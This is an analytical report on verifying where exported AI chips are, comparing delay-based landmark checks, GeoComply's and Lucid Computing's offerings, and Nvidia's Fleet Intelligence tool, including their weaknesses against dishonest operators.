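Suppose a checker in Seoul sets the limit from ordinary traffic. Since replies from Busan normally take 10 milliseconds, the checker concludes that a chip with this reply time is at most about 325 km away. But an operator with a better connection than Microsoft's could get the same time from farther away. The physical limit is almost 1,200 km beyond the checker's.

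If a chip replies in 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 km, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. With a faster link, it could be up to 1,500 km away. Brass and Aarne found no research on how much time a better connection would save in practice. The 500 km gap shrinks as the reply time falls. A chip that replies in 1 millisecond can't be more than 150 km away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a close landmark is also a good defence against faster links.

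An operator can always delay a chip's reply. This could mislead a checker trying to pinpoint the chip, but it can't make a chip in China pass the check, as long as someone follows up on slow replies.

A sensible compromise would be to use ordinary traffic to choose which chips to check more closely, and to clear a chip only if it passes the light-speed limit or, where the risk is low, the fibre limit.

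### How often do honest chips fail?

A strict limit on reply time produces false alarms, in which a chip fails the check even though it is where it should be. Seoul is about 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea, so a landmark there can rule out China only if the reply arrives within 2.6 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel that distance and back. A chip in Busan with a typical reply time of 10 milliseconds would fail. Better equipment wouldn't solve the problem, because even a straight fibre from Busan would take 3.3 milliseconds, but a landmark in Busan probably would. North Korea is harder to rule out from Seoul, because the border is only 38 km away and the limit would be 0.25 milliseconds.

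One pair of cities isn't enough to estimate how common false alarms would be. The closest thing to a false-alarm rate is still Brass and Aarne's rough estimate for the light-speed limit, which is perhaps more than half.

When congestion is the cause, taking two measurements may correct for it. The landmark sends an ordinary ping to the chip's registered internet address, then a challenge for the chip to sign. Congestion should slow both messages equally, so the difference between the two times should equal the signing time, which the manufacturer can measure in advance. Suppose the ping takes 10 milliseconds, the signed reply takes 12, and signing takes 1. The remaining millisecond suggests that the chip is up to 150 km from the machine that answered the ping.

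The comparison costs little to run and could show that a chip isn't at its registered address. But it is less certain than the light-speed limit, because congestion can change between the two messages and signing times may vary. The ordinary ping is also unsigned, so the checker has to either trust the equipment that answers it or compare the result with those from other machines on the same network.

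The IAPS outline would have the checker repeat a failed measurement, look at the route the messages took and ask the internet provider about it before anyone opens an investigation. Repetition alone can help a lot. If 2% of honest chips failed each check (an assumed rate), a single round would flag 20,000 out of a million, but only eight would fail three times in a row if every failure were random. Many failures wouldn't be random, though, and repeating the check wouldn't fix those. For example, if a landmark in Seoul can't clear a chip in Busan one day, that chip and every other chip in the building will fail again the next day.

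### What does silence mean?

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in storage or behind a new firewall. Before treating a missing response as evidence of smuggling, a checker needs to know how often chips that are where they should be fail to respond.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examines failures on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, using 895 days of data for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s. The servers were unavailable for 0.6% to 0.7% of the time, or about nine to ten minutes a day. Many of these outages would end before the next location check, though one memory error put a server out of action for 19 hours.

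Over the same periods, Delta's operators replaced four A100s and two H100s. Avellar and Grunewald put the replacement rate at about 0.45% a year. Because this rests on only six replacements in roughly 1,340 GPU-years, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.16% to 0.97%.

The rate may also be too low for newly exported chips. It excludes Delta's early test period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators were still replacing faulty hardware. Many new data centres would go through a similar period just as location checks began. Delta's GPUs also ran at only 41% to 51% of capacity on average, according to Cui and colleagues, and a commercial AI company might use its GPUs more heavily.

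Suppose a million exported chips have all been running and answering checks, and Delta's rates apply to them. In any single round of checks, 6,000 to 7,000 chips would not answer because their servers were down. Over a year, owners would replace about 4,500 chips, which would never answer again.

Suppose also that every diverted chip stops responding to location checks. How strongly a missing response suggests diversion then depends on how many chips smugglers divert and how many honest owners sell, store or retire chips without telling anyone. In the table, only the number of replacements is based on an observed rate.

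| Diverted per year (assumed) | Sold, stored or retired without a report (assumed) | Replaced (at Delta's 0.45%) | Total silent | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 0 | 4,500 | 14,500 | 69% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 30,000 (3%) | 4,500 | 44,500 | 22% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 18% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 30,000 (3%) | 4,500 | 35,500 | 3% |

If smugglers divert 1% of the chips and honest owners report everything except breakdowns, more than two-thirds of the silent chips are diverted. If honest owners also leave 3% of chips unreported, the share falls to less than a quarter. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of diversion when records are good. The IAPS outline would require owners to report events such as a resale or a retirement. An owner could account for a broken chip by presenting it or by showing that the manufacturer had taken it back.

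The outline also suggests that chips could be designed to slow down or stop working after failed checks, which would give owners a strong reason to keep them responding to checks. It recommends this only after thorough testing, since a fault in the system could otherwise disable honest customers' machines.

A failure to respond is also stronger evidence when many chips stop responding together. At Delta's rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, or roughly one a week. If 200 stopped responding in the same week, breakdowns would be a very unlikely cause. A power cut or a damaged cable could explain it, but the chips should then start responding again after repairs.

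Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres. Breakdowns at Delta's rate would explain fewer than 2,000 of the missing chips, even if Megaspeed had run all 136,000 of its imported GPUs for three years. The rest could still have an honest explanation, such as storage or an unreported sale.

### Chips that have never answered

All the chips in the example were already running. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that delay-based checks couldn't detect diversion in transit, because new chips can't respond to a check until someone installs them. This is true while the chips are travelling, but a chip registry could reveal the diversion later.

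Assume that exporters ship a million chips a year at a steady pace, and that each chip takes 60 days to come online. At any moment, about 164,000 chips would not yet be online and could not be checked, far more than the 4,500 that owners would replace in a year. If the registry recorded when each chip was shipped, and the buyer had to bring it online within 90 days, the checker could list every chip that missed the deadline.

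Some of the chips that missed the deadline would belong to honest buyers still waiting for a building or a power connection. The others could have been running in China for weeks by then. BIS probably wouldn't get those back, but it would know which exporter and buyer to question before it allowed another shipment.

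## What do GeoComply and Lucid Computing offer?

A remote location check needs landmark servers, a reliable way to identify each chip, and people to follow up on slow or missing replies. GeoComply and Lucid Computing each offer part of this. GeoComply has spent years locating phones and laptops, and now markets a delay-based service to chip exporters. Lucid's software proves what a machine is running, but its location check is still in development. Neither firm's product documents describe a test in which the firm located an AI chip.

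### From gamblers to chips

GeoComply's older business is confirming where people are. Each American state regulates online gambling itself, so a betting company has to know that a customer is inside a state that allows the bet. GeoComply also works for streaming services, which often have the right to show a film or a match only in certain countries.

Checks on phones and laptops usually combine several signals. A phone can report its GPS position and the Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts within range, and the betting company can see the phone's IP address. An app on the phone can also look for signs of cheating, such as a program that supplies a false GPS position or a connection that lets someone control the device remotely.

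Most of this doesn't work for an AI chip. A server in a data centre normally has no GPS receiver, Wi-Fi radio or mobile modem. ASF and GeoComply accept that satellite positioning suits laptops, tablets and phones, and that AI chips need a different approach. The server has an internet address, but GeoComply acknowledges in its product description, *Location verification for export controls*, that address databases alone can't give the assurance that export compliance requires. Software for detecting cheating is also less effective on a server, because a data centre's engineers control every program that runs outside a trusted execution environment, whereas few gamblers can rewrite their phone's operating system.

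A betting company can also refuse a bet if the location check fails, so gamblers have a reason to keep the app installed and their location settings on. An AI chip works just as well after a failed check, unless its manufacturer or a regulator has arranged a penalty. GeoComply's success with gamblers is therefore weak evidence that it could get smugglers to cooperate with location checks.

GeoComply has experience running large numbers of checks, recognising VPN traffic and keeping records for regulators. It has worked in regulated industries for more than 15 years, and its technology is on more than 200 million devices. That is probably more machines than an export scheme would need to check for years, so volume shouldn't be an obstacle, but this experience doesn't show that its checks would be accurate for AI chips.

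ASF and GeoComply also argue from financial sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) expects banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and other online financial services to keep out customers in sanctioned countries, and recommends using location data to do so. According to the paper, American authorities have fined financial institutions billions of dollars over the past five years for serving people in those countries. The precedent supports the legal argument that a regulator can accept location data as part of a compliance programme. It gives much less support to the technical case for locating chips, because the customers were people using ordinary devices.

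### A service for exporters

GeoComply markets its export product to the compliance teams of companies that sell chips. The service measures delay to help determine whether a chip is in the country its owner declared, in a high-risk region or in a "country of concern". The result is a country or group of countries, which is usually what an exporter needs. The service also flags unexpected movement and signs of location masking, such as VPN traffic.

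GeoComply doesn't describe how it detects masking, but it could compare how long an ordinary ping and a signed reply take. If a chip in Shenzhen answered through a VPN server in Kuala Lumpur, the signed reply would take at least 17 milliseconds longer than the ping, even at the speed of light. But data centres also use VPNs for ordinary reasons, such as linking a company's sites, so a flag would only justify questioning the owner.

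An exporter that buys the service can set the thresholds, choose who is told about a suspicious chip and decide what happens next. Some flexibility is necessary, because a threshold that works in Singapore would be useless near a border. But the exporter profits from the sale, so letting it decide how much suspicion is enough to act on creates a conflict of interest.

Two exporters could also treat the same measurement differently. One could pass the chip in Busan because its reply time is normal for that city, while the other could refer it for investigation because it fails the light-speed limit. If BIS wants a pass to mean the same thing from every exporter, it will have to set the thresholds itself or make exporters disclose theirs.

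GeoComply invites exporters to book a demonstration, but its product description lists no customers, price, accuracy figures or tests on AI chips. Before relying on the service, an exporter would want to know how often it wrongly fails a chip's location and how often it wrongly passes one.

### The design in the February 2026 paper

In the design from the joint paper with ASF, as in the IAPS outline, the chip first proves its identity, and the landmarks then ping it and time the replies. Trusted organisations control the landmarks, which the paper calls "Ground Truth" servers, and keep them in friendly countries.

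The design therefore has the same gap, because the CPU could answer the pings while the AI chip is somewhere else. A CPU in Kuala Lumpur could pass the identity challenge to a chip in Shenzhen and return the signature. This would delay the signature, but the design doesn't time it. ASF and GeoComply don't explain how they would prevent this. A finished product would have to time a signed reply, or use attestation to prove that the program answering the pings is in the same machine as the chip.

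The landmarks also ping one another. Because the distances between them are known, a round trip that is impossibly fast reveals a fault. Singapore and Hanoi are about 2,200 km apart, so a round trip between them takes about 15 milliseconds even at the speed of light. If two landmarks registered there record 8 milliseconds, at least one of them is somewhere else or is reporting a false time. A third landmark can help identify the faulty one. If the Hanoi landmark also records an impossible time with one in Tokyo, while the time between Singapore and Tokyo is plausible, the Hanoi landmark is probably at fault.

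ASF and GeoComply claim that this prevents anyone from compromising a single point in the network, which is too strong. An attacker who controls a landmark could have it answer the other landmarks honestly and falsify only the times for certain chips, so the pings between landmarks would look normal. The method is also worse at detecting a landmark that has moved away from the others, because the longer times would look like congestion.

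Timing has known weaknesses, such as network congestion and indirect cables. ASF and GeoComply respond that a well-designed system will have features that improve accuracy and detect "complex spoofing techniques", but they don't describe those features or report any measurements. Their paper therefore proposes a system but isn't evidence that GeoComply has a working one.

Its best example of why checks should be repeated is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. ASF and GeoComply cite a report in The Information that DeepSeek has used thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H100 and which the United States doesn't allow into China. Data centres in other countries allegedly installed the chips, and server companies inspected them before smugglers took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. An inspector who visited before the chips were removed would have found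 nothing wrong, but a weekly remote check would have shown within days of their removal that thousands of chips had stopped responding, and the owner would have had to account for them.

The service is less suited to the export licences that BIS now considers for some chips going to China. These licences can cover the H200, but ASF and GeoComply argue that location checks are still necessary because Chinese state-owned companies and military users can't receive it. But a check that returns only a country can't distinguish a licensed buyer in Beijing from a military laboratory across the city. Telling them apart would require a landmark in or beside the licensed data centre, and the paper puts the landmarks in friendly countries. For chips that are legally in China, the service could show little more than whether they have left.

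### What does an AI Passport prove?

Lucid started from a different problem: a company using an AI system on somebody else's computer can't see what the computer is doing. Lucid's co-founders are Kristian Rönn, its chief executive, and Greg Kollmer, according to *Lucid Computing*, a profile by the research fellowship programme MATS. Rönn previously worked on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kollmer helped develop a wireless sensor network that gives early warning of landslides.

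Lucid's platform runs AI models inside trusted execution environments and gives the models' users evidence of what is running. In April 2026 it was in private alpha, an early stage open only to invited users. Lucid Computing's *Lucid Developer Platform* warned that features and prices could change.

The evidence is a signed certificate called an AI Passport. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Passports*, it names the application and the type of trusted execution environment, and includes a digital fingerprint of the software and a proof from the hardware. It also lists the safety programs that monitor the model for things such as personal data or attempts to manipulate it. Lucid calls these programs "auditors", but they are unrelated to export auditors.

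According to Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs*, a Passport relies on ordinary attestation. When a user requests one, Lucid's verification service asks the trusted execution environment for a signed report, and issues the Passport if the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The report includes fingerprints of the model, the safety programs, the surrounding software and the settings. If the operator changes any of these, its fingerprint changes. A hospital could use the Passport to confirm that the model reading its patients' records is the one it approved, and that the system includes the program for detecting personal data.

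Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* describes how users can check the hardware without relying on Lucid, by downloading the evidence and testing it against certificates from AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Users still depend on Lucid for the software, because they compare its fingerprint with a list that Lucid publishes, and a match doesn't show that the software does what Lucid claims.

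Lucid also warns that attestation is a snapshot and doesn't prove that the software is still running. A Passport is valid for 30 days by default, though the customer can choose a shorter period. Thirty days would be long enough to unplug a server in Malaysia and ship it to China, so an export officer would need a fresh attestation at every check. The officer would also have to check that the Passport came from real hardware, because Lucid lets developers practise with simulated hardware. It marks the resulting Passports as not hardware-attested.

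Another difficulty for export enforcement is that the Passport mainly describes the CPU, not the GPU that an officer needs to locate. The environments it names are features of Intel and AMD processors and of Amazon's cloud, and its published format has no separate field for a GPU. Nvidia's H100 and newer chips can produce their own attestation, and Lucid explains how to check it. An officer would also need that attestation, and proof that the GPU and the CPU are in the same machine.

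### How does Lucid establish location?

The attestation steps in Lucid's document don't show where a chip is, although Lucid states there that hardware "proves execution location". A genuine H100 can produce an equally valid signature in Frankfurt and in Shenzhen. None of the four fingerprints describes a place, and the Passport's published format has no field for one.

Lucid's other documents point to a more ordinary method. Lucid Computing's *GDPR Compliance Guide*, on the European Union's data protection law, says the customer picks a cloud region, such as one of Google's in western Europe, and can tell the platform to block processing anywhere else. The guide attributes the location check to hardware attestation but doesn't explain how attestation would reveal a location. Lucid's *Technical Glossary* is clearer about the shared machines that Lucid manages. Customers can choose the United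 States, the European Union, Asia-Pacific or no restriction, and Lucid enforces the choice by sending their requests to machines in that region. The customer then relies on Lucid and the cloud provider to know where those machines are.

For data protection this may be enough, since Google has little reason to lie about the location of its own data centre. In a smuggling case the operator is the suspect, so a location label supplied by the operator is very weak evidence. The regions are also too broad, because Asia-Pacific normally includes both Malaysia and China.

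One example in Lucid Computing's *Architecture Overview* looks more like a measurement. A "Sovereignty" program reports that a request involves the United States, with a location confidence of 0.95. Lucid doesn't explain how it calculates this number. It could mean that one in 20 such results is wrong, or it could be a score with no tested error rate.

Lucid Computing's *Auditor Catalog* adds to the uncertainty, because it contains only one official program, the LLM Judge, and no separate Sovereignty program. The LLM Judge uses a language model to check an AI system's inputs and outputs. Lucid matches it to 36 legal and industry frameworks, which don't include US export controls. Ten of them, including China's personal data law, have clauses about where data may go. A language model can't work out a chip's location from the text of a conversation, so something else would have to supply it.

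Lucid is working on a better method. It contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open standard for proving which country a CPU or GPU is in by using physical limits on how far away it can be. MATS lists the open questions for research fellows, including how the method could fail and "which guarantees survive real network conditions". Lucid also wants the fellows to consider what evidence a regulator would need to enforce export controls. These are the right questions, but Lucid probably hasn't answered them yet, since it is recruiting people to study them.

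### A testbed for outsiders to attack

In 2026, Lucid announced a project that could produce stronger evidence. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, it will install verification equipment in a working cluster at an unnamed government-funded research institute. The first version uses two servers with eight H100s each. The servers will run real workloads while the institute's security team tries to defeat the equipment.

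| Claim to be tested | Evidence | Published target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips run | An identity anchored in the server's hardware | Detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location |
| How the operator uses them | Declared jobs compared with power and network readings | Estimate computing from power use to within 10%, and detect network traffic above an approved limit |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation from trusted execution environments | None specific to this claim |

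Lucid also aims to fix every serious security flaw that the testers find.

The design needs extra hardware in each server. A control module starts before the rest of the machine, checks the firmware of the other components, gives the server its identity and signs readings of its power use. According to Lucid's glossary, the signing key in such a module comes from tiny manufacturing differences, an idea similar to the GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested. A programmable network card measures traffic, and a separate device limits it.

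Another computer in the cluster, the "Assurance Node", compares all these readings with a signed list of the jobs the operator declared. It then issues a receipt, linked to the previous one so that nobody can remove a receipt unnoticed. The system doesn't keep the contents of the traffic.

The location test is the vaguest of the three. Lucid says that the control module provides an identity "against which physical location is audited", but the published design includes no landmarks or timing. The target also doesn't specify a distance, deadline or permitted rate of false alarms. A system could meet it by detecting that somebody had disconnected a server, even if it couldn't determine where the server went next. That would still be useful, because the owner would have to explain the disconnection.

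The module is also part of the server, while export controls mainly concern the GPUs inside the server. A good attack would be to remove the GPUs and leave the module running where it was. Lucid's target covers the location of the GPUs, so the testers have good reason to try this.

The test of how the operator uses the chips goes beyond what a location firm normally offers. Lucid's architecture document lists four signals that distinguish training a model from running one: the structure of the GPU's programs, network traffic, power use and memory use. In training, for example, power use stays high and the GPUs keep exchanging results. To disguise training, an operator would have to falsify all four consistently.

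This could help with some of the breaches that a location check misses, such as a Malaysian data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. It couldn't settle such a case alone, because BIS's November 2026 rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, and training for a Chinese company produces much the same signals as training for anyone else.

A 10% error would matter little in the testbed, where it equals the work of fewer than two GPUs. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a consistent 10% underestimate could hide the work of 10,000. So whether the errors cancel out or are all in the same direction will matter as much as their average size.

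The testing arrangements are the strongest part of the project. The institute writes the plan of attack, and Lucid doesn't review it in advance. The planned attacks include replacing the memory chip that holds a server's firmware, breaking in through debugging ports, forging attestations and power readings, sending data by hidden routes, and physically tampering with the equipment. Lucid has promised to publish the results, including failures, under rules agreed before testing begins.

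The test will still differ from a real case in one way, because the institute has agreed to host the equipment and the testers have to play a dishonest operator. If they fail to break the system, the value of that result will depend on how much time, money and access they had. A state-backed smuggler could keep a stolen server for months and then try again on another.

Lucid acknowledges that sixteen GPUs aren't a frontier cluster, and it calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips "unsolved". At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 chips would require 12,500 servers, each with its own control module, and somebody would have to confirm that the equipment was properly installed and still in place. Lucid also expects to measure and reduce side channels (indirect leaks of information, such as through timing or power use), but not to eliminate them.

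Lucid can check only computers whose owners have declared them and fitted the equipment, which is its most important limit for export enforcement. A smuggler who diverts a server on its way to the buyer will never install a control module, so the system could protect that server only if the manufacturer had installed the module before sale.

Lucid plans to end the project with a working demonstrator, prototypes of the control module and network card, and an open design for others to adapt. It expects the project to take 18 months, so the full results are due in mid-2027 at the earliest. There seem to be no public results yet.

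### How do the two firms compare?

GeoComply offers evidence about a chip's location, and Lucid mostly offers evidence about a machine's identity and behaviour.

| | GeoComply's export service | Lucid's AI Passport | Lucid's testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the chip in the declared country? | What software is the machine running? | Have the GPUs moved, how are they used, and which model is loaded? |
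| Evidence | Reply times and flags for masking | Signed attestation | Attestation with signed power and network readings |
| Hardware | Landmarks outside the data centre, and a usable key in each chip | Processors with trusted execution environments | Control modules and network cards as well |
| Stage | On the market, with no named customer | Private alpha in April 2026 | Pilot announced in 2026 |
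| Published test of locating AI chips | None in its product documents | None in its product documents | Planned for changes of location |

GeoComply's approach should be easier to extend to many data centres because one landmark can check every chip in a city, while Lucid's testbed equipment has to go into each server. But Lucid's equipment could show that somebody had tampered with a server or used it for undeclared work, which reply times can't show.

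The two kinds of evidence would work better together. GeoComply's design needs proof that the pings reach the registered chip, and attestation could help supply it. Lucid needs a location measurement that doesn't depend on the operator, which landmarks could supply. A combined system would time a reply from a hardware-attested program, but it would still have to tie the GPU to the machine that replied.

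GeoComply is the more established company, but Lucid has made the more useful commitment about evidence. An exporter choosing between them today would have little evidence from either. GeoComply could cheaply strengthen its case by placing a few chips at known addresses in Southeast Asia and publishing how often its service identified the correct country. Lucid already presents its records as evidence for "Auditors and Assessors" in *Compliance Documentation*, though the controls it refers to there aren't export controls.

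Both firms also compete with Nvidia's own location software. Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. These operators have little reason to pay for a second tool unless BIS or a customer wants a check that doesn't depend on the company selling the chips.

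## What do these firms need from Nvidia and other chip makers?

Any firm can rent landmark servers, but GeoComply and Lucid depend on Nvidia, a competitor, for signed replies from its chips. Nvidia decides which of its chips can sign a reply, what they can sign and how outsiders can tell that a signature is genuine.

### The key, the firmware and the certificates

Nvidia puts a private key into each chip at the factory, and nobody can safely add one later. It also issues the certificates that authenticate the matching public keys, and writes the firmware that uses the private key. Brass and Aarne thought existing chips could probably respond to location challenges after a firmware update, but Nvidia would have to release it because its GPUs accept only firmware it has signed.

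Nvidia developed these parts for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the operator of a rented machine. Its GPUs have had this feature since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and the newer Vera Rubin chips also have it. In a May 2026 introduction to its fleet-management software, Nvidia describes how a GPU proves that it is genuine:

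1. A program on the server asks the GPU for "evidence", a set of measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The GPU signs the evidence, using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

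A pass shows that the GPU is real and that nobody has altered its firmware.

### What can an outside firm do without Nvidia's help?

Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, is an example of how outside verifiers rely on Nvidia to assess a GPU. Intel's software collects evidence from the GPU with a new random number, and Trust Authority sends it to Nvidia's service. Trust Authority then copies Nvidia's findings into its own certificate, which Intel signs and the customer receives.

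A verifier does not need to contact Nvidia for every check. Intel's documentation mentions a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs, and Lucid explains how users can test the evidence themselves. Both methods still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values. If Nvidia stopped publishing reference values for new firmware, an outside firm could confirm which chip had signed the evidence but not whether its firmware was genuine.

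| Part of a location check | Who controls it | What an outside firm can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Private key in the chip | Nvidia | Request a signature, if the operator cooperates |
| Firmware that answers | Nvidia | Use the existing attestation routine, but not speed it up |
| Certificates and reference values | Nvidia | Check evidence against published copies |
| Landmark servers and timing | Anyone | Everything |

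If the operator cooperates, an outside firm can already identify many recent chips. It can't get them to reply quickly, because the attestation routine measures and signs much more than a single random number. Reply speed matters most near a border. The distance-bounding protocol that Brands and Chaum described would need new firmware.

The firms also depend on CPU makers. Intel advises customers to attest the CPU and GPU together, because a GPU's trusted execution environment relies on the CPU's to establish trust in the GPU and manage the encrypted channel between them. Attesting both makes it harder to pair a registered GPU with an impostor server. But it doesn't measure the length of the channel, so it can't by itself prove that the two processors are in the same building.

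### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, became publicly known in December 2025, when Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. That month, Nvidia presented it as an optional service for keeping GPUs running well and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, a sensitive point in China. The software is free and has been generally available since May 2026.

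The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings of power use, temperature, workload and errors to Nvidia's cloud service, along with details of the hardware and software. The agent can't change any settings. Nvidia publishes its source code, so customers can see what the agent collects and outside firms can study the code.

According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent runs on every generation of data centre GPU since Ampere, which includes the A100. But it can attest only the two newest:

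| Generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

Hopper's absence from the last column is surprising, since Hopper chips can attest when a customer uses confidential computing. Nvidia's installation notes suggest this is because Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs with confidential computing switched off, a state in which Hopper chips probably can't sign evidence. The tool can therefore monitor most of the older chips in the smuggling cases but can't identify them cryptographically. The same is true of the H200, which BIS may now license for sale to China.

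Without attestation, Nvidia has to trust what the agent reports. A dishonest operator, who controls the server, could alter the agent to keep sending plausible temperatures for an H100 that had left the building. This would fail with a B200, because Nvidia checks the chip's signature daily or on demand. The operator could still forward each request to the real B200 in another country and return its signature, unless Nvidia also timed the reply.

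### Where does the location come from?

According to press reports from December 2025, the software would estimate a chip's location by combining readings from the GPU with the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers (TechInformed, summarising Reuters). Tom's Hardware added that this would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, and that Nvidia hadn't formally confirmed that the software could determine a location at all.

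Nvidia's public documentation describes a much simpler system, in which customers sort their servers into "compute zones" that stand for a region or a data centre. In an early version, described in the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new server appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone. In later versions, the operator can enter the zone as an optional label when enrolling the agent. *Grouping and Tagging* explains that each zone has a location and that customers can edit the zone's details. The *Fleet Intelligence* release notes up to version 1.9 mention fields for the location of a server and of its zone, but don't mention timing replies or using landmarks.

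A label that the operator types is no better evidence than the paperwork that came with the chips. Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report that Nvidia signs digitally. A BIS officer could use the signature to confirm that nobody had altered the report after Nvidia issued it, but not to confirm that the operator's label was accurate.

Nvidia may have an undocumented way to measure location, and its public claims have become stronger. On 30 November 2026, it described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the "identity and location" of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia's cloud service could time its exchanges with the Fleet Intelligence agent without the customer noticing. But the agent runs on the CPU, so, as with GeoComply's design, the CPU could answer while the GPU is somewhere else. Some operators also connect the agent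 through a proxy, a machine that passes traffic on. A simple ping would reach only the proxy, so Nvidia would have to time a reply from the agent itself.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A single landmark could establish that distance only if a reply through fibre came back within about 0.3 milliseconds, so the landmark would have to be in or near the same city as the chip. Nvidia could show how accurate its checks are by publishing its method and the results of a test at known addresses.

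### Who can switch it off?

The operator can stop the agent or remove its credentials with a single command, and Nvidia would then stop receiving data. Fleet Intelligence shows customers what share of their servers has been online over the past ten days and when each was last seen. Customers can set it to drop servers that have been offline for a while, though these remain in the inventory reports. If 200 GPUs disappeared from a data centre in one week, the service would have a record of it, but an enforcer would learn of it only if Nvidia or the customer shared that record.

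Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that a tool customers choose to install is a weak deterrent to smugglers. Nvidia has since made it less optional. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date and named no penalty for an operator that stops the agent.

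The service covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement will raise that number, but it wouldn't cover every kind of smuggler. For example, it wouldn't have applied to the sham property company in Florida that sent A100s to China, because that company wasn't a foreign neocloud.

### What Nvidia told Bill Foster

Representative Bill Foster, a Chip Security Act sponsor who wants a trusted module inside data centres, says Nvidia has privately accepted that tracking is feasible. MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives responded to the subject of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing.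 Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment, and its trade association had publicly called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible".

Foster is campaigning for the bill and is the only source for the conversation, so his account alone is modest evidence, but it fits other reporting. When he began preparing chip-tracking legislation in 2025, he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia began promoting Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location less than three weeks after the magazine's article. It is now hard to argue that Nvidia can't build a location check. Foster's account doesn't establish how accurate the check would be, which chips it would cover or how well it would resist a dishonest operator.

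Foster also said that he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Nvidia may have a commercial motive, since tracking may make its chips less attractive to some buyers. Nvidia said publicly that October that diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. Epoch AI's central estimate contradicts this, putting diverted computing power at about a third of China's total.

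### Other makers and suppliers

Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. This shows that a large operator finds it practical to track its hardware. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, because Google runs the data centres where it uses these chips and has no reason to fake their location.

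A firm that wanted to check every exported AI chip would need usable keys and certificates from each designer, including AMD. If the security company Fortaegis or the chip-equipment maker Multibeam offered a way to give each chip an identity that is hard to copy, a designer or server maker would have to adopt it during manufacture. That could help with future chips, but not with the hundreds of thousands already in China or on their way there.

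### Is there room for an independent firm?

Unlike GeoComply and Lucid, Nvidia controls the keys, offers its tool for free, and can refuse to sell chips to customers who won't install it. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval for GPUs. He would presumably say the same of a rival tool, so demand depends mostly on what BIS accepts.

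Outside firms would still have part of the market. Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds, not to universities, ordinary companies or other buyers, and its tool doesn't cover other designers' chips. They could also build on Fleet Intelligence. Since version 1.6, customers have been able to retrieve all their data through a software interface, so a customer could let GeoComply compare its own timing with Nvidia's identity checks. But a firm that relied on the interface would depend on a competitor, which could change or withdraw it.

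The stronger argument for an independent check is that Nvidia profits from the sales it would be checking. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Carlo Caro, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). Huang told senators the opposite in December 2026. He may have believed both statements when he made them, but an enforcer who relied on Nvidia's public assessment in 2025 would have had little reason to look for missing chips.

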